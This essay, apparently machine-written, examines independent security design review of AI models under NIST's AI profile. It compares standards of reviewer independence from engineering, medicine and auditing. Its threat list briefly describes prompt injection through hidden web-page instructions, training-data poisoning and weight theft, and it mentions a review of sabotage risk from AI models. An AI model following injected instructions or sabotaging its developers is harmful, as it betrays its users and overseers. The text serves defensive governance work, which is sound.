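# Independent security design review of AI models before release

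## What a security design review of an AI model examines

A security design review checks a system's design against its security requirements and the risks its developers have identified. The reviewer works from documents, such as architecture diagrams, specifications, and lists of who can access what, and can start before anyone has written the code. When the system is an AI model, the review also covers the training data, the machines and software that do the training, the storage that holds the finished model, and the connections through which people and other programs use it.

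US guidance on such reviews comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes technical standards and guidelines. Its Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) is a voluntary set of practices for all kinds of software. NIST released version 1.1 as SP 800-218 in February 2022. In July 2024, it adapted the framework to AI model development in SP 800-218A, *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024). This document (the AI profile) is a "community profile", NIST's term for a set of SSDF practices with additions for one field of use. In both documents, the design review is task PW.2.1, where PW stands for "Produce Well-Secured Software".

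### Code review, red-teaming and audit

Code review comes later in development than design review and is narrower. A person reads the source code and looks for faults. Booth and colleagues distinguish this from code analysis, in which tools do some or all of the reading. Red-teaming requires a running system. The AI profile's glossary defines it as a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system. In practice, people attack the system as an opponent would. An audit is a periodic check, usually of practice against records. Booth and colleagues recommend periodic audits of AI models as a way to find vulnerabilities that earlier work missed, but do not specify what the auditor should do.

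A design review can catch flaws that other kinds of review might miss or find late. Suppose a company plans to let its evaluation team run a new model on a test cluster connected to the storage that holds the master copy of the model. A design reviewer can see this connection on the network diagram and object months before training ends. A code reviewer would check that the script that loads the model handles passwords properly, and might well approve it, since the script does what the design calls for. A red team would have to break out of the test cluster to reach the storage, and would report nothing if it ran out of time first. An auditor might notice from access logs a year later that evaluation accounts had copied files they didn't need.

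The main reason to review a model's design is to address security early. *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025), a draft revision of the general framework, states as a rule that the earlier developers attend to security, the less effort and money they need to reach the same level of it. It does not quantify the saving. The rule probably matters more for AI models, because the AI profile's advice on fixing vulnerabilities includes considering the time and expense of rebuilding a model. Fixing a fault in how data enters training can require training the model again, whereas a programmer may patch a login page in an afternoon.

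### What counts as the design of a model

The AI profile's glossary does not define the design of a model, so a reviewer has to work out what to review from tasks throughout the document, each of which deals with building or protecting one part. Together, the tasks cover six parts. In the table, "weights" are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds, and the "training pipeline" is the chain of software that takes in data and produces a trained model.

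| Part of the design | What Booth and colleagues recommend or ask developers to consider |
|---|---|
| Architecture and training method | Choose both in line with recommended practice for cybersecurity, privacy and reproducibility; keep a record of why the developer selected this model |
| Training data flows | Verify the integrity of the data and, where known, its origin; analyse it for signs of poisoning and tampering before use; document which data has no known origin |
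| Training pipeline | Give each component the least access it needs; monitor training activity and changes to stored models continuously |
| Storage of and access to the weights | Permit only indirect access; keep the weights apart from the training data; consider barring all human access; add measures such as encryption, digital signatures and approval by several people |
| Test and other development environments | Separate them from each other as far as feasible; keep sensitive data inside approved environments |
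| Interfaces to users and tools | Log, analyse and validate all inputs and outputs; encode them so that they cannot run unauthorized code |

Much of a reviewer's work concerns the connections between these parts. For example, Booth and colleagues recommend that developers store reward models separately from the AI models and the data. A reward model scores another model's outputs during training, and so steers what that model learns. Someone who could alter the reward model could change the finished product's behaviour without touching its weights or training data, and a reviewer who checked only how the weights were protected would miss this risk.

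The AI profile covers data sourcing, design, training, fine-tuning, evaluation and the integration of a model into other software, but not the deployment and operation of AI systems. It therefore largely excludes the servers on which a company runs its model for customers, although a thief can steal the weights from those servers as well as from the training cluster. A pre-release review of everything that trains, tests and serves a model needs requirements from other sources for the serving systems.

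Security tasks can also be missed when several companies share responsibility for a system. One firm may produce the model, a second may host it inside a larger system, and a third may buy the result. Booth and colleagues suggest that the buyer use an agreement to establish which party is responsible for each task and how that party will attest to having done it. Without such an agreement, each firm could review only its own side of an interface, leaving the connection between them unreviewed.

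### The threats a reviewer starts from

A review against identified risks presupposes that somebody has identified them. In the SSDF that is the job of task PW.1.1, under which developers carry out risk modelling. The commonest form is the threat model, a structured account of who might attack a system, by what route and with what effect. Booth and colleagues recommend that developers of AI models add threats specific to AI, and they name seven examples:

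- poisoning of training data, in which an attacker plants material in the data so that the model learns something the attacker wants;
- malicious code or other unwanted content in inputs and outputs, such as a web page with hidden instructions that the model then follows;
- denial of service through adversarial prompts, meaning queries that somebody has built to tie up or crash the system;
- supply chain attacks, which arrive through a dataset, a software library or a ready-made model from outside;
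- unauthorized disclosure of information;
- theft of the weights, which gives the thief the model itself, free of whatever controls the developer had placed around it;
- misconfiguration of data pipelines, which needs no attacker at all.

Developers should also consider updating the risk model periodically after release to cover later versions and derivatives of the AI model. They should consider checking that the model is not on a critical path where it makes significant security decisions without a human involved. Developers can check this in advance only from a design document, because it depends on the model's place in a larger system.

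The seven threats are examples, and none directly describes a model under test that attacks systems outside its test environment. The closest is "unwanted content in outputs", but a reviewer who took that in its usual sense would look for text filters and would not ask what the test machines can reach over the network. The developer of a model that can operate tools and run code would have to add this threat, and a reviewer who found it missing would have good reason to ask for a revised threat model.

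### What task PW.2.1 asks for

Under PW.2.1 the reviewer has to "confirm and enforce" that the design meets all of the security requirements and deals satisfactorily with the identified risks. NIST illustrates the task in SSDF 1.1 with six examples:

1. Review the design to confirm that it addresses the applicable security requirements.
2. Review the risk models from the design stage to see whether they appear to identify the risks adequately.
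3. Review the design to confirm that it deals satisfactorily with the risks in those models.
4. Have the designer correct any failure to meet the requirements.
5. Change the design, the strategy for responding to the risk, or both, if the design cannot meet the requirements.
6. Record the findings, for instance in the specification, the issue tracker or the threat model.

Checking the risk models can reveal omissions that the other checks would miss. For example, a threat model might list criminals and foreign intelligence services but not the company's own employees. A design with strong outer defences that lets two hundred engineers read the weights could then meet every requirement derived from that threat model and address every listed risk. A reviewer would notice the problem only by asking whether the list was complete.

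The designer makes the corrections, so the reviewer does not become one of the designers during the review. Developers can also approve an exception, a recorded departure from a requirement, under the neighbouring task PW.1.2. The word "enforce" is stronger than anything in the examples, none of which gives the reviewer the power to hold up a release. NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework* project page describes the examples as notional and does not require any one of them or any combination.

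### "And/or" in the general framework, "and" for AI

The two documents differ in who, or what, carries out the review. The relevant words are these:

- SSDF 1.1: "who were not involved with the design and/or 2) automated processes"
- AI profile: "who were not involved with the design and 2) automated processes"

The general framework, the SSDF, allows a developer to have the design reviewed by a "qualified person (or people)" who took no part in it, by automated processes in the toolchain (the set of programs that developers use to build and test software), or by both. The AI profile requires both for AI models. A company that checked every design with automated tools but never had an independent person review it would therefore satisfy the SSDF on this point but not the AI profile.

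Booth and colleagues mark the task as modified from SSDF 1.1, so the change was deliberate. It is one of only three tasks from that general framework that they reworded. The table containing the change gives no reason for it. They also rate the task "High", the top of three grades, which they define as critically important for the security of AI model development compared with other tasks. However, 21 of the profile's 48 tasks have this grade, so it does little to set the task apart.

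For most tasks, the column beside the grade lists recommendations specific to AI. PW.2.1 is the only one of the 21 high-priority tasks for which that column reads "No additions to SSDF 1.1". The profile calls for a human review of an AI model's design as well as an automated one, but the only examples it offers developers are six that NIST wrote for software in general. It has no guidance on which design documents the reviewer should see, what the reviewer should know about machine learning, or whether a new training run calls for a new review. Booth and colleagues do recommend that developers retest a model whenever they retrain it or add a source of data.

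Later work at NIST has not filled this gap. NIST's *DevSecOps Practices* (2026), open for comment from September 24 to November 9, 2026, demonstrates the SSDF with commercially available tools. The project draws on both the general framework and the AI profile, but NIST states in the introduction that it will not specifically address machine learning operations, the routines developers use to train and manage models.

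### Which version is in force

Booth and colleagues wrote the AI profile in response to Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which instructed NIST to produce a companion to the SSDF for generative AI (models that produce content such as text and images) and dual-use foundation models (very large general-purpose models that could pose serious risks to security or public safety). NIST published the final profile, which builds on version 1.1 of the SSDF, on July 26, 2024.

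Version 1.2 of the SSDF has been in draft since December 17, 2025. NIST wrote it in response to a different order, Executive Order 14306, which called for an update of the framework. The draft adds two practices, on continuous improvement and on reliable software updates, and a few examples. One new example is that developers should consider sharing their threat models with customers under controlled disclosure. Task PW.2.1 keeps its "and/or" and the same six examples, and NIST's list of changes does not include it. Harold Booth and Michael Ogata worked on both the AI profile and the draft, so they knew of the stricter wording. They left the general text alone, which suggests that they regard the double review as a requirement specific to AI.

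NIST planned to publish the final version 1.2 by March 31, 2026, but appears to have missed that date. Its project page, updated April 13, 2026, still presented version 1.1 as the final text, and at the end of May its *Executive Order 14306* page still announced the draft. It is unclear whether the final version has come out since then and how PW.2.1 is worded in it.

### Voluntary, and about cybersecurity only

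The AI profile is voluntary for organizations outside government. Booth and colleagues describe it as a starting point for planning and say explicitly that it is not a checklist. They expect each organization to weigh risk, cost and feasibility, and to adapt or omit items as needed. This makes the "and" in PW.2.1 much less strict. A developer could decide, after analyzing the risks, that automated checks are enough for a given model, and could still claim to have used the profile as intended.

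The other limit is that the SSDF and the AI profile address only cybersecurity risk. Booth and colleagues refer readers to other NIST publications for privacy, intellectual property and bias. The glossary defines dual-use foundation models partly by their potential to help non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, yet a design review under PW.2.1 would examine only whether somebody could steal or tamper with a given model, not whether it can provide such help. A model could therefore pass the review even if its capabilities made it unsafe to release.

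### Why a model is harder to review than ordinary software

In ordinary software, a reviewer can usually trace a requirement to a component. If accounts must lock after five wrong passwords, some part of the design counts the attempts. A requirement that a model must not reveal confidential training data has no such component. Compliance depends on the model's weights, which Booth and colleagues note are not final until training and fine-tuning are over. At the design stage, the reviewer can examine the measures around the model, such as filters on the training data, limits on outputs and plans for testing, but not the behaviour they are meant to secure, because it does not exist yet.

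Reviewing a model only after training has limits. Booth and colleagues warn that some models may be too complex to inspect thoroughly with ease, which could allow arbitrary code to run undetected. They recommend protecting the weights with cryptographic hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. It can show that the file has not changed since the hash was computed, but not whether training had already put something harmful inside.

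A reviewer of a conventional system can treat code as separate from the data it acts on. This separation does not hold for AI models because, as Booth and colleagues point out, weights, training data and user queries can form closed loops that an attacker may manipulate. Queries also arrive in plain human language, so a reviewer cannot list the permitted inputs and check that the design rejects all others. Some of the training data may come from unknown or untrusted sources. Developers change code, data and settings through repeated trial, a process that Booth and colleagues call more an art than an exact science, so the design they train may differ from the one the reviewer approved.

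They advise separating the parts of a model that ordinary security practices can cover from the parts they cannot. These practices can cover the source code that defines the architecture, because developers can track its versions and reproduce it. Such assurance is hard to get for some other stages, especially data collection, data processing and training. For those stages, they ask developers to provide as much assurance as possible and to document which parts remain uncovered.

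## What makes a reviewer independent

The only condition of independence in task PW.2.1 is that the person who reviews a model's design must not have been involved in designing it. This stops designers from approving their own work, and a company can check it by comparing the reviewer's name with the names on the design documents. It doesn't cover who employs the reviewer, who pays for the review, or what happens to a reviewer who delivers bad news. The word "involved" is also vague. It could exclude an engineer who answered one question from the designers, yet perhaps allow the executive who set the launch date.

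Engineers in other fields have used stricter tests of independence for decades. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering, describe a software checking team's independence as freedom to operate without interference or restraint. They call independence the most misunderstood feature of such teams and warn that tight deadlines and budgets can push managers to cut the checking just when the software is changing most.

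### Technical, managerial and financial independence

The best-known definition comes from IEEE 1012, an engineering standard on verification and validation (V&V). Verification checks that each stage of development meets the conditions that applied at its start, and validation checks that the product does what its users need. In an annex to the 2004 edition, IEEE (2005) divided independence into three kinds:

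- **Technical:** the reviewers took no part in the development and form their own understanding of the problem and of how the system solves it. They use their own analysis tools, or first test any shared tools for errors that could hide faults.
- **Managerial:** the reviewers belong to an organization separate from both the developers and the program's managers. They choose what to examine, how and when. They send findings to both groups at the same time, without needing the developers' approval.
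- **Financial:** somebody outside the development organization controls the review budget, so the developers can't starve a review by spending its money elsewhere.

NIST's condition covers only the first part of technical independence. A reviewer who reads the designers' summary, accepts their account of the threats and runs their tools would still meet NIST's condition.

The annex is informative, so a company can comply with the standard without following the annex. IEEE (2025) has since replaced the 2004 edition with IEEE 1012-2024, but *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), a paper on checking software that AI agents produce, still attributes the same three kinds of independence to the standard.

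The 2004 annex also grades the five commonest ways to organize a review:

| Form | Who reviews | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | An organization separate from the developer | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Modified | A group that the main contractor selects and that reports to it | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous |
| Integrated | A separate organization that works side by side with the developers | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous |
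| Internal | The developer's own staff, preferably not the people who built the system | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Embedded | The developer's own staff, who attend the designers' meetings and mainly check that they follow procedure | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

An AI company that has its own security engineers review a model's design is using the internal form. IEEE warns that these reviewers may share the assumptions that led the designers to miss an error, that colleagues may press them to go easy, and that managers may divert their budget when the project runs late. The benefit is that the reviewers already know the system, which matters when few outsiders understand how the company's training cluster works.

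In the IEEE scheme, how much independence a system needs depends on the severity of an error's consequences and the likelihood of the conditions that lead to them. IEEE combines the two into a level from 1 to 4. Extensive financial or social loss counts as "catastrophic". If the theft of a leading model's weights belongs in that category, the system that stores them would be at level 3 even if the conditions for a theft rarely arose, and at level 4 if they were probable. IEEE considers the modified form suitable for level 3, and says that regulations and standards generally require the classical form for level 4. By this standard, an internal review would not be enough for the weights. The comparison is loose because IEEE wrote the scheme mainly for software errors, whereas a thief deliberately looks for the unlikely conditions.

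Separate staff may still make the same mistakes. *Who Verifies the Builder?* cites an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that independently developed versions of a program failed in correlated ways. The experiment studied programmers, but the same worry applies to reviewers. Two engineers who trained at the same company and start from the same threat model could both overlook the same attacker. This is why it makes sense to ask a reviewer to list the likely threats before reading the designers' list.

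### Grades of separation in cars and aircraft

ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles, grades the distance between the reviewer and the work. 42how, a website on automotive engineering, gives the four grades in the 2018 edition:

- I0: the check is advisable, and if the company does it, a different person should carry it out.
- I1: a different person should carry out the check.
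- I2: the person should come from a different team and not report to the same direct supervisor.
- I3: the person should come from a different department or organization, independent of the one responsible for the work in its management, its resources and its "publishing rights", which presumably means the authority to release.

NIST's condition roughly matches I1. I2 requires only that the reviewer have a different boss, which is easy for a company to arrange and removes the most direct way to pressure the reviewer. I3 is harder to arrange because a second department needs enough people who understand the work.

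These grades apply to only some of what car engineers check. *Design Assurance Evaluation of Microcontrollers for safety critical Avionics* (2018) compared ISO 26262 with DO-254, the aviation standard for electronic hardware, and found that the car standard calls for independence only in "confirmation measures", which are checks on work products, on the output of processes and on whether engineers followed their plans. The lack of independence elsewhere was one reason the paper rated the car standard's verification below DO-254's. According to *Who Verifies the Builder?*, the aviation software standard DO-178C scales both the amount of verification and its independence with the software's level.

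Car and aircraft makers have a rule for when a colleague's review is enough. Task PW.2.1 has no such rule and sets the same condition for a small model that sorts invoices as for one that can find flaws in other people's software.

### What happened to the medical-device rule

US regulations once required an independent reviewer in design reviews of medical devices. Under 21 CFR 820.30(e), which took effect in 1997, each review had to include at least one person without direct responsibility for the design stage under review. This was a modest requirement, since everyone else at the review could be a designer.

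That rule is no longer in force. On February 2, 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) switched to a regulation built on ISO 13485, the international quality standard for medical devices. Section 820.10(c) of the current text, the eCFR's *Quality Management System Regulation* (2024), requires manufacturers to follow clause 7.3 of the ISO standard, which covers design and development. Section 820.30 is now empty.

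Before the rule became final, several commenters pointed out that it no longer explicitly required an independent reviewer, and FDA agreed in its *Medical Devices Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024). Clause 7.3.5 of ISO 13485 calls for representatives of the functions concerned with the stage under review, along with other specialist personnel. FDA considers this flexible enough for a company to balance its staffing against "the important contribution of independent review", and lets manufacturers choose whom to include. At a town hall in January 2026, Tonya Wilbon of FDA likewise said that the clause "does not explicitly require independent reviewers", but that the agency expects people who can provide meaningful oversight, according to the transcript, FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation* (2026).

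An outside reviewer is therefore no longer required, although one is still expected. A manufacturer can now comply with the wording by inviting the engineers responsible for a stage and a specialist from their own team. An inspector who objected would have to argue that the oversight was not meaningful, which is much harder than showing that nobody on the attendance list came from outside the team.

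FDA's reply contains no data on whether the independent reviewers had caught anything. The nearest figure is an estimate, cited in an FDA presentation, that adequate design controls might have prevented 44% of voluntary recalls between October 1983 and September 1989. That estimate covers design controls as a whole and doesn't isolate the reviewer's contribution. FDA seems to have dropped the reviewer requirement in order to match the international standard, not because the requirement had failed. Less than six months after FDA published the new rule, Booth and colleagues moved in the opposite direction with a voluntary AI profile that asks for both a human reviewer from outside the design and automated checks, whereas the general SSDF accepts either.

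### Five hard cases

An engineer who commented on an early draft of the design can still review the parts she didn't help to design. A literal reading of NIST's words would exclude her, since commenting is a kind of involvement. That reading would be a mistake, because it would punish companies for asking for criticism early, when changes are easier to make. In IEEE's integrated form, reviewers look at interim work all the time, and IEEE counts this as a partial loss of technical independence that faster feedback may offset. If the engineer pointed out that the test cluster could reach the master copy of the weights, she found a fault and remains independent. If she proposed the gateway that the team then built between them, she helped to design it, and somebody else should review it.

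A reviewer who reports to the project lead passes NIST's test but should not count as independent for any model whose theft or misuse would do serious harm. Such a reviewer would reach I1 but not I2 on the ISO 26262 scale. The lead is responsible for the launch date, writes the reviewer's appraisal and can decide how much time the review gets. Even without a threat, a reviewer with one doubtful finding and a boss three weeks behind schedule may well report the finding as a suggestion. The remedy is for a manager outside the project to assign the reviewer and to receive the findings at the same time as the project does.

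The independence of a security team that wrote the requirements is harder to judge, because a design review involves two questions. The first is whether the design meets the requirements. The team is well placed to answer this because it took no part in the design and knows what each requirement was for. The second is whether the requirements and the threat model cover the real risks, and here the team would be reviewing its own work. Two recent papers support dividing the job. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026), a scheme for deciding when work by AI agents may move forward, reserves one of its higher grades of independence for a reviewer who can change neither the work nor the policy and criteria that apply to it. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) states as a principle that "those who set rules do not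 apply them".

The second principle goes too far for an internal design review, because it would exclude the people who know the requirements best. The security team can reasonably check the design against its own requirements, provided that it cannot quietly relax one during the review and that someone else judges whether the list is complete. The team also loses its independence wherever it wrote a solution into a requirement. For example, if it wrote "Store the weights behind product X" instead of "No single employee can copy the weights", it made a design decision that it should not review.

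IEEE's definition of financial independence covers who controls the review budget, but not what the reviewer stands to gain from the release. An engineer in a separate department with a protected budget could meet all three of IEEE's tests while holding company stock worth several times her salary. Barring every shareholder, however, would leave most AI companies with no internal reviewers. The form of the reward also matters, because a bonus for launching by June pays out even if someone steals the weights in July, whereas shares she cannot sell for four years would lose value. She is independent enough for routine reviews if she discloses her shares and none of her pay is tied to the launch. She should not be the only human reviewer when her finding could delay a major release, for instance shortly before the company sells shares to the public.

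The last kind of reviewer is an outside firm that the developer pays. It has no part in the design and no boss inside the company, so it usually has more technical and managerial independence than an employee. Its financial independence depends on which part of the developer holds the budget and on what else the firm sells. A firm with other business tied to the developer could lose more than its review fee by writing a harsh report. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with employee-like access. Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to companies. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported that neither company's press release addressed the possible conflict.

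Taking no fee makes a reviewer less dependent on developers, but not fully independent. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, takes no payment from AI companies or their employees apart from free use of their products. It has disclosed that this free use and its access to unreleased models give it an incentive to stay on good terms with them. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* proposes a more thorough remedy, in which a selection committee, not the developer, would assign the verifier, and an independent fund would pay it as it reached set milestones. A developer can improve matters without such a fund. An outside firm can count as independent if it is paid a fixed fee from the board's budget whatever the result, sells the developer nothing else, and can take its findings directly to the board. If the project team hires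 the firm and can decline to hire it again, the firm is roughly as independent as an employee who reports to the project lead.

### Internal audit

All five of these people would review a particular design. A company can also employ internal auditors to check whether its reviews work. Internal audit is standard in listed companies, banks and public bodies. Internal auditors examine how an organization governs itself, manages risk and controls its operations, and they report to the board of directors instead of to the managers whose work they examine.

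Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, apply the idea to the developers of the most capable models. A chief audit executive would draw up a plan based on the company's largest risks for the board to approve. Some audits would examine the models, for example whether tests for dangerous capabilities reflect real behaviour. Others would examine the systems around the models, including access controls and protection of the weights. A third group would examine decisions, such as who can override a release gate (a point where a model must meet set conditions before it moves on). The quality of design reviews belongs partly to each of the last two groups. An auditor could take the records of ten reviews and check who reviewed each design, whom that person reported to and whether the designers corrected the faults.

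Gomez and colleagues compare three ways to staff the audit function. An in-house team knows the company and can see sensitive material without sending it outside, but outsiders may doubt its impartiality. A fully outsourced team looks more independent and is quick to set up, but it may not understand the company's technology. The company also has to share secrets with it, which is awkward when the audit is partly about protecting secrets. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixture, in which the chief audit executive is an employee and brings in outside specialists for particular audits. The executive can then keep the most sensitive files inside the company and let the specialists work from validated answers. METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models worked largely this way. METR relied on Anthropic's responses to detailed assumptions instead of inspecting the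 underlying evidence. This protects secrets, but the outsider's conclusion can be no more reliable than the company's answers.

People who understand AI security well enough to audit it often come from the teams that built the controls. Gomez and colleagues discuss the cooling-off period that banking supervisors use, which bars staff from auditing anything they recently helped design. The same rule would suit design reviewers who change teams. An engineer who left the storage team last month may have no formal role in its new design but still be defending choices she made in the old one.

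High-risk areas are typically audited once a year, which is slow compared with AI development. Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 figure of one major model release roughly every 110 days, so about three releases could pass between audits. They recommend adding quicker reviews when needed after an incident or sudden change. These give limited assurance within six to eight weeks, which is still around half of a 110-day cycle. Annual audits are better suited to governance and stable systems, because rules such as who may approve an exception change less often than the models do.

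A clean audit of governance can also mislead. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, the US credit bureau that suffered a large data breach in 2017. The company had risk registers and procedures for handling incidents, but it had not patched known vulnerabilities, which attackers exploited. A file of signed design reviews could give the same false reassurance.

### Auditors from outside

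Outside auditors have so far worked with AI companies on terms the companies agreed to. NPR reported in autumn 2026 that no law mandated third-party evaluations of AI models, and that the EU's AI Act only recommends them to large developers. Illinois SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028.

The federal approach is voluntary. On September 29, 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House that included a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess safety practices. Evaluators mostly test how a finished model behaves, while auditors mostly examine what a company does. A company could keep the pledge by working with either one, without showing the design of its next model to anyone outside the company.

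Outsiders can also lack the time to do the work. NPR reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate the Astra model before its public release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and received four days. According to a voluntary standard that SecureBio uses for its disclosures, an evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another group that studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice. None of the tests of independence in IEEE 1012 directly covers whether reviewers have enough time, though managerial independence comes close because it includes their right to set their own schedule.

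A periodic audit and a design review also examine different things. Suppose an auditor visits a developer every March to check whether the company reviewed its designs over the past year. The auditor samples five of thirty designs and finds that two reviewers reported to the project lead. The board reads the report and changes the rule for the following year. The auditor would notice that one test cluster was connected to the master copy of the weights only if that design was in the sample, and by then the model might have been on sale since November. A design reviewer would see that connection before anyone built it, but would not know that another team had skipped its review. A company with only the annual audit has nobody independent looking at the next model's design, and Illinois's audit requirement would not by itself change that.

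Independent outside reviewers can review each design. NASA's independent verification and validation program takes part in the reviews of individual missions. According to NASA's *Independent Verification and Validation Technical Framework* (2023), the program's analysts plan their work around the mission's milestones, including the preliminary and critical design reviews. They assess the review material, attend the meeting and report any severe issues, whether the documents meet the milestone's criteria, and what the project should do next. The project's managers still decide whether to proceed. To keep the work affordable, the analysts concentrate on the parts of the system where a failure would matter most. For an AI developer, weight storage and the network around the test machines would be obvious places to start.

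## Why the designers' own review is not enough

The people who designed a system know it better than anyone else, and they will normally check it themselves. The argument for adding a reviewer from outside the design team has three premises:

1. Designers overlook flaws that follow from their own assumptions.
2. They have reasons to want the design passed.
3. A second reviewer's oversights differ from theirs.

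If these hold, a reviewer who took no part in the design will find flaws that would otherwise reach release.

A flaw can survive the designers' own review because they miss it or because they notice it and don't fix it. Suppose the engineers who designed the storage for a model's weights assumed that only the training cluster would read them. They would have no reason to check what the test machines can reach, and a second reviewer would help only if she didn't make the same assumption. Now suppose one of the engineers noticed the connection to the test cluster three weeks before launch and decided to leave it for the next version. A second reviewer would then help even if she were no more observant than the designers, provided she had less to lose by reporting it.

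There are no known trials of independent design review for AI models, so the evidence has to come from other work, mainly programming, proofreading and pollution control. That evidence is strongest on incentives and weakest on the claim that people have trouble spotting their own mistakes, though most engineers would probably accept that claim without evidence.

### Whether designers miss their own mistakes

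A fair test would give a design to its author and to someone equally skilled, allow them the same time, and count the flaws each finds. Software inspection, in which people read code or designs to find faults, would be the natural place to run this test, but no inspection study found so far makes the comparison.

Brunskill and Samuel, in *Experience in Software Inspection Techniques* (1995), call the value of a second, independent reader "a well-established psychological fact". They suggest that this reader needs no extra experience, because seeing the program fresh is enough. They cite two textbooks in support. Their own experiment compared inspection with testing, not authors with other readers, so it did not test this claim. Its headline figure, that inspection found 60% of the serious errors in two small programs, was an assumption they took from earlier work.

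*Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020) describes a study of an IBM system in which inspection found 38 defects per thousand lines of code and unit tests, which run small pieces of a program separately, found 8. Inspection accounted for 82% of all the defects found. This is good evidence for reading a system carefully before running it, but it is little evidence about who should do the reading. The inspection team that Michael Fagan of IBM originally proposed included the designer, so designers may well have caught some of those defects themselves.

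The closest thing to a direct test comes from proofreading. In *The Generation Effect in Reading and Proofreading*, Daneman and Stainton (1993) had people spend 30 minutes writing an essay about student life. Twenty minutes later, the writers proofread either their own essay or someone else's, and they found fewer errors in their own than in an unfamiliar one. But participants who first read an error-free version of the other person's essay found more errors in it than those who had not. Knowing what a text should say apparently helps, up to a point. After a second experiment with a two-week gap, Daneman and Stainton concluded that the writers' disadvantage probably came from extreme familiarity with the essay rather than from having written it.

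That result is not very secure. The same disadvantage did not appear in one later eye-tracking experiment and was weak and statistically non-significant in a second, even though the researchers had participants study their own texts until they knew them very well.

Typing errors are also a poor model for design flaws. A writer who notices that she has typed "student like" for "student life" knows at once that it is wrong. But an engineer who believes that the test machines cannot reach the weights can read the network diagram ten times and find it consistent with that belief. It hardly takes an experiment to show that designers miss flaws of this kind, because the design will look correct to the designer as long as she holds the mistaken assumption. Nobody seems to have measured how many serious flaws are of this kind and how many are slips that a designer would catch on a careful second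 reading.

Designers should still do that second reading. Individual engineers who follow the Personal Software Process review their own detailed design before they write code and their own code before they compile it. They record the type of each defect and the time it took to find and fix. *Quality Is Free*, an article on the method, argues in its subtitle that such personal reviews improve quality at no cost. If designers review their work first, an independent reviewer can spend her time on the design's assumptions instead of on missing labels.

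### What designers stand to gain from a pass

An engineer's bonus, appraisal and standing with colleagues may all depend on a launch. Economists have studied outside auditors to see whether interests like these change what people report. Such auditors have less at stake in the work they check than its designers do.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomized trial run with the environmental regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors needed new certification every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years running, and could lose their certificate over a false report. Yet plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on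 average for an audit, when the work would have cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common type in the trial. At that price, some auditors presumably skipped some of the measurements.

The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The old system continued at 240 of them. At the other 233, Duflo and colleagues changed four things:

- They drew an auditor at random for each plant, and the plant had to use that auditor.
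- They paid auditors from a central pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year, whatever the report contained.
- They sent staff from independent engineering colleges to repeat a random 20% of the readings. Auditors knew the odds but not which plants would receive a visit.
- In the second year, they paid between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings.

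Near the end, the colleges also took repeat readings at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. This let Duflo and colleagues compare reported pollution with actual pollution in both groups.

| | Plant chooses and pays the auditor | Auditor assigned, paid from the pool and re-checked |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles at 75–100% of the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
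| Repeat readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Gap between the share of readings that auditors reported as legal and the share that were legal, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

Under the old system, auditors reported many plants as just below the limit when few really were. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but the remaining cluster just below the limit shows that some continued.

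Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report pollution within the legal limit where the new rules applied, so better auditors did not cause the change. The trial tested the four changes together and cannot show which mattered most. However, reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that the payments had their own effect. Duflo and colleagues expect the parts to depend on each other. For instance, a flat fee would do little if plants could still choose auditors known for leniency.

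The auditors under the old system had taken no part in designing the plants, so they would have met NIST's condition for a design reviewer. They still reported falsely, apparently because the plants could choose somebody else next time. This is uncomfortable for AI companies, and it supports the earlier concern about who hires and pays the reviewer.

The trial compared two groups of outsiders, so it supports the premise about designers only indirectly. If a small audit fee can bias an outsider's report, the prospect of promotion can probably bias an insider's. But designers also have a reason to be honest that the auditors lacked. Auditors who invented readings lost nothing when a river got dirtier, while an engineer whose storage design lets a thief copy the weights will probably have to explain it. Designers at an AI company may therefore be more likely to play down a doubtful finding than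 to fabricate a favorable one.

Pollution is also easier to re-check than a design. A pollution level has a true value that another engineer can measure ten days later, but two honest reviewers may disagree about whether a design "deals satisfactorily" with a risk. A company could still copy the re-checks by giving one in five reviewed designs to a second reviewer, without telling the first reviewer which ones, and looking for serious flaws that the first report left out. Paying reviewers for accuracy would be harder to copy, because paying them per finding would lead them to report many trivial flaws.

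### Whether two reviewers miss the same flaws

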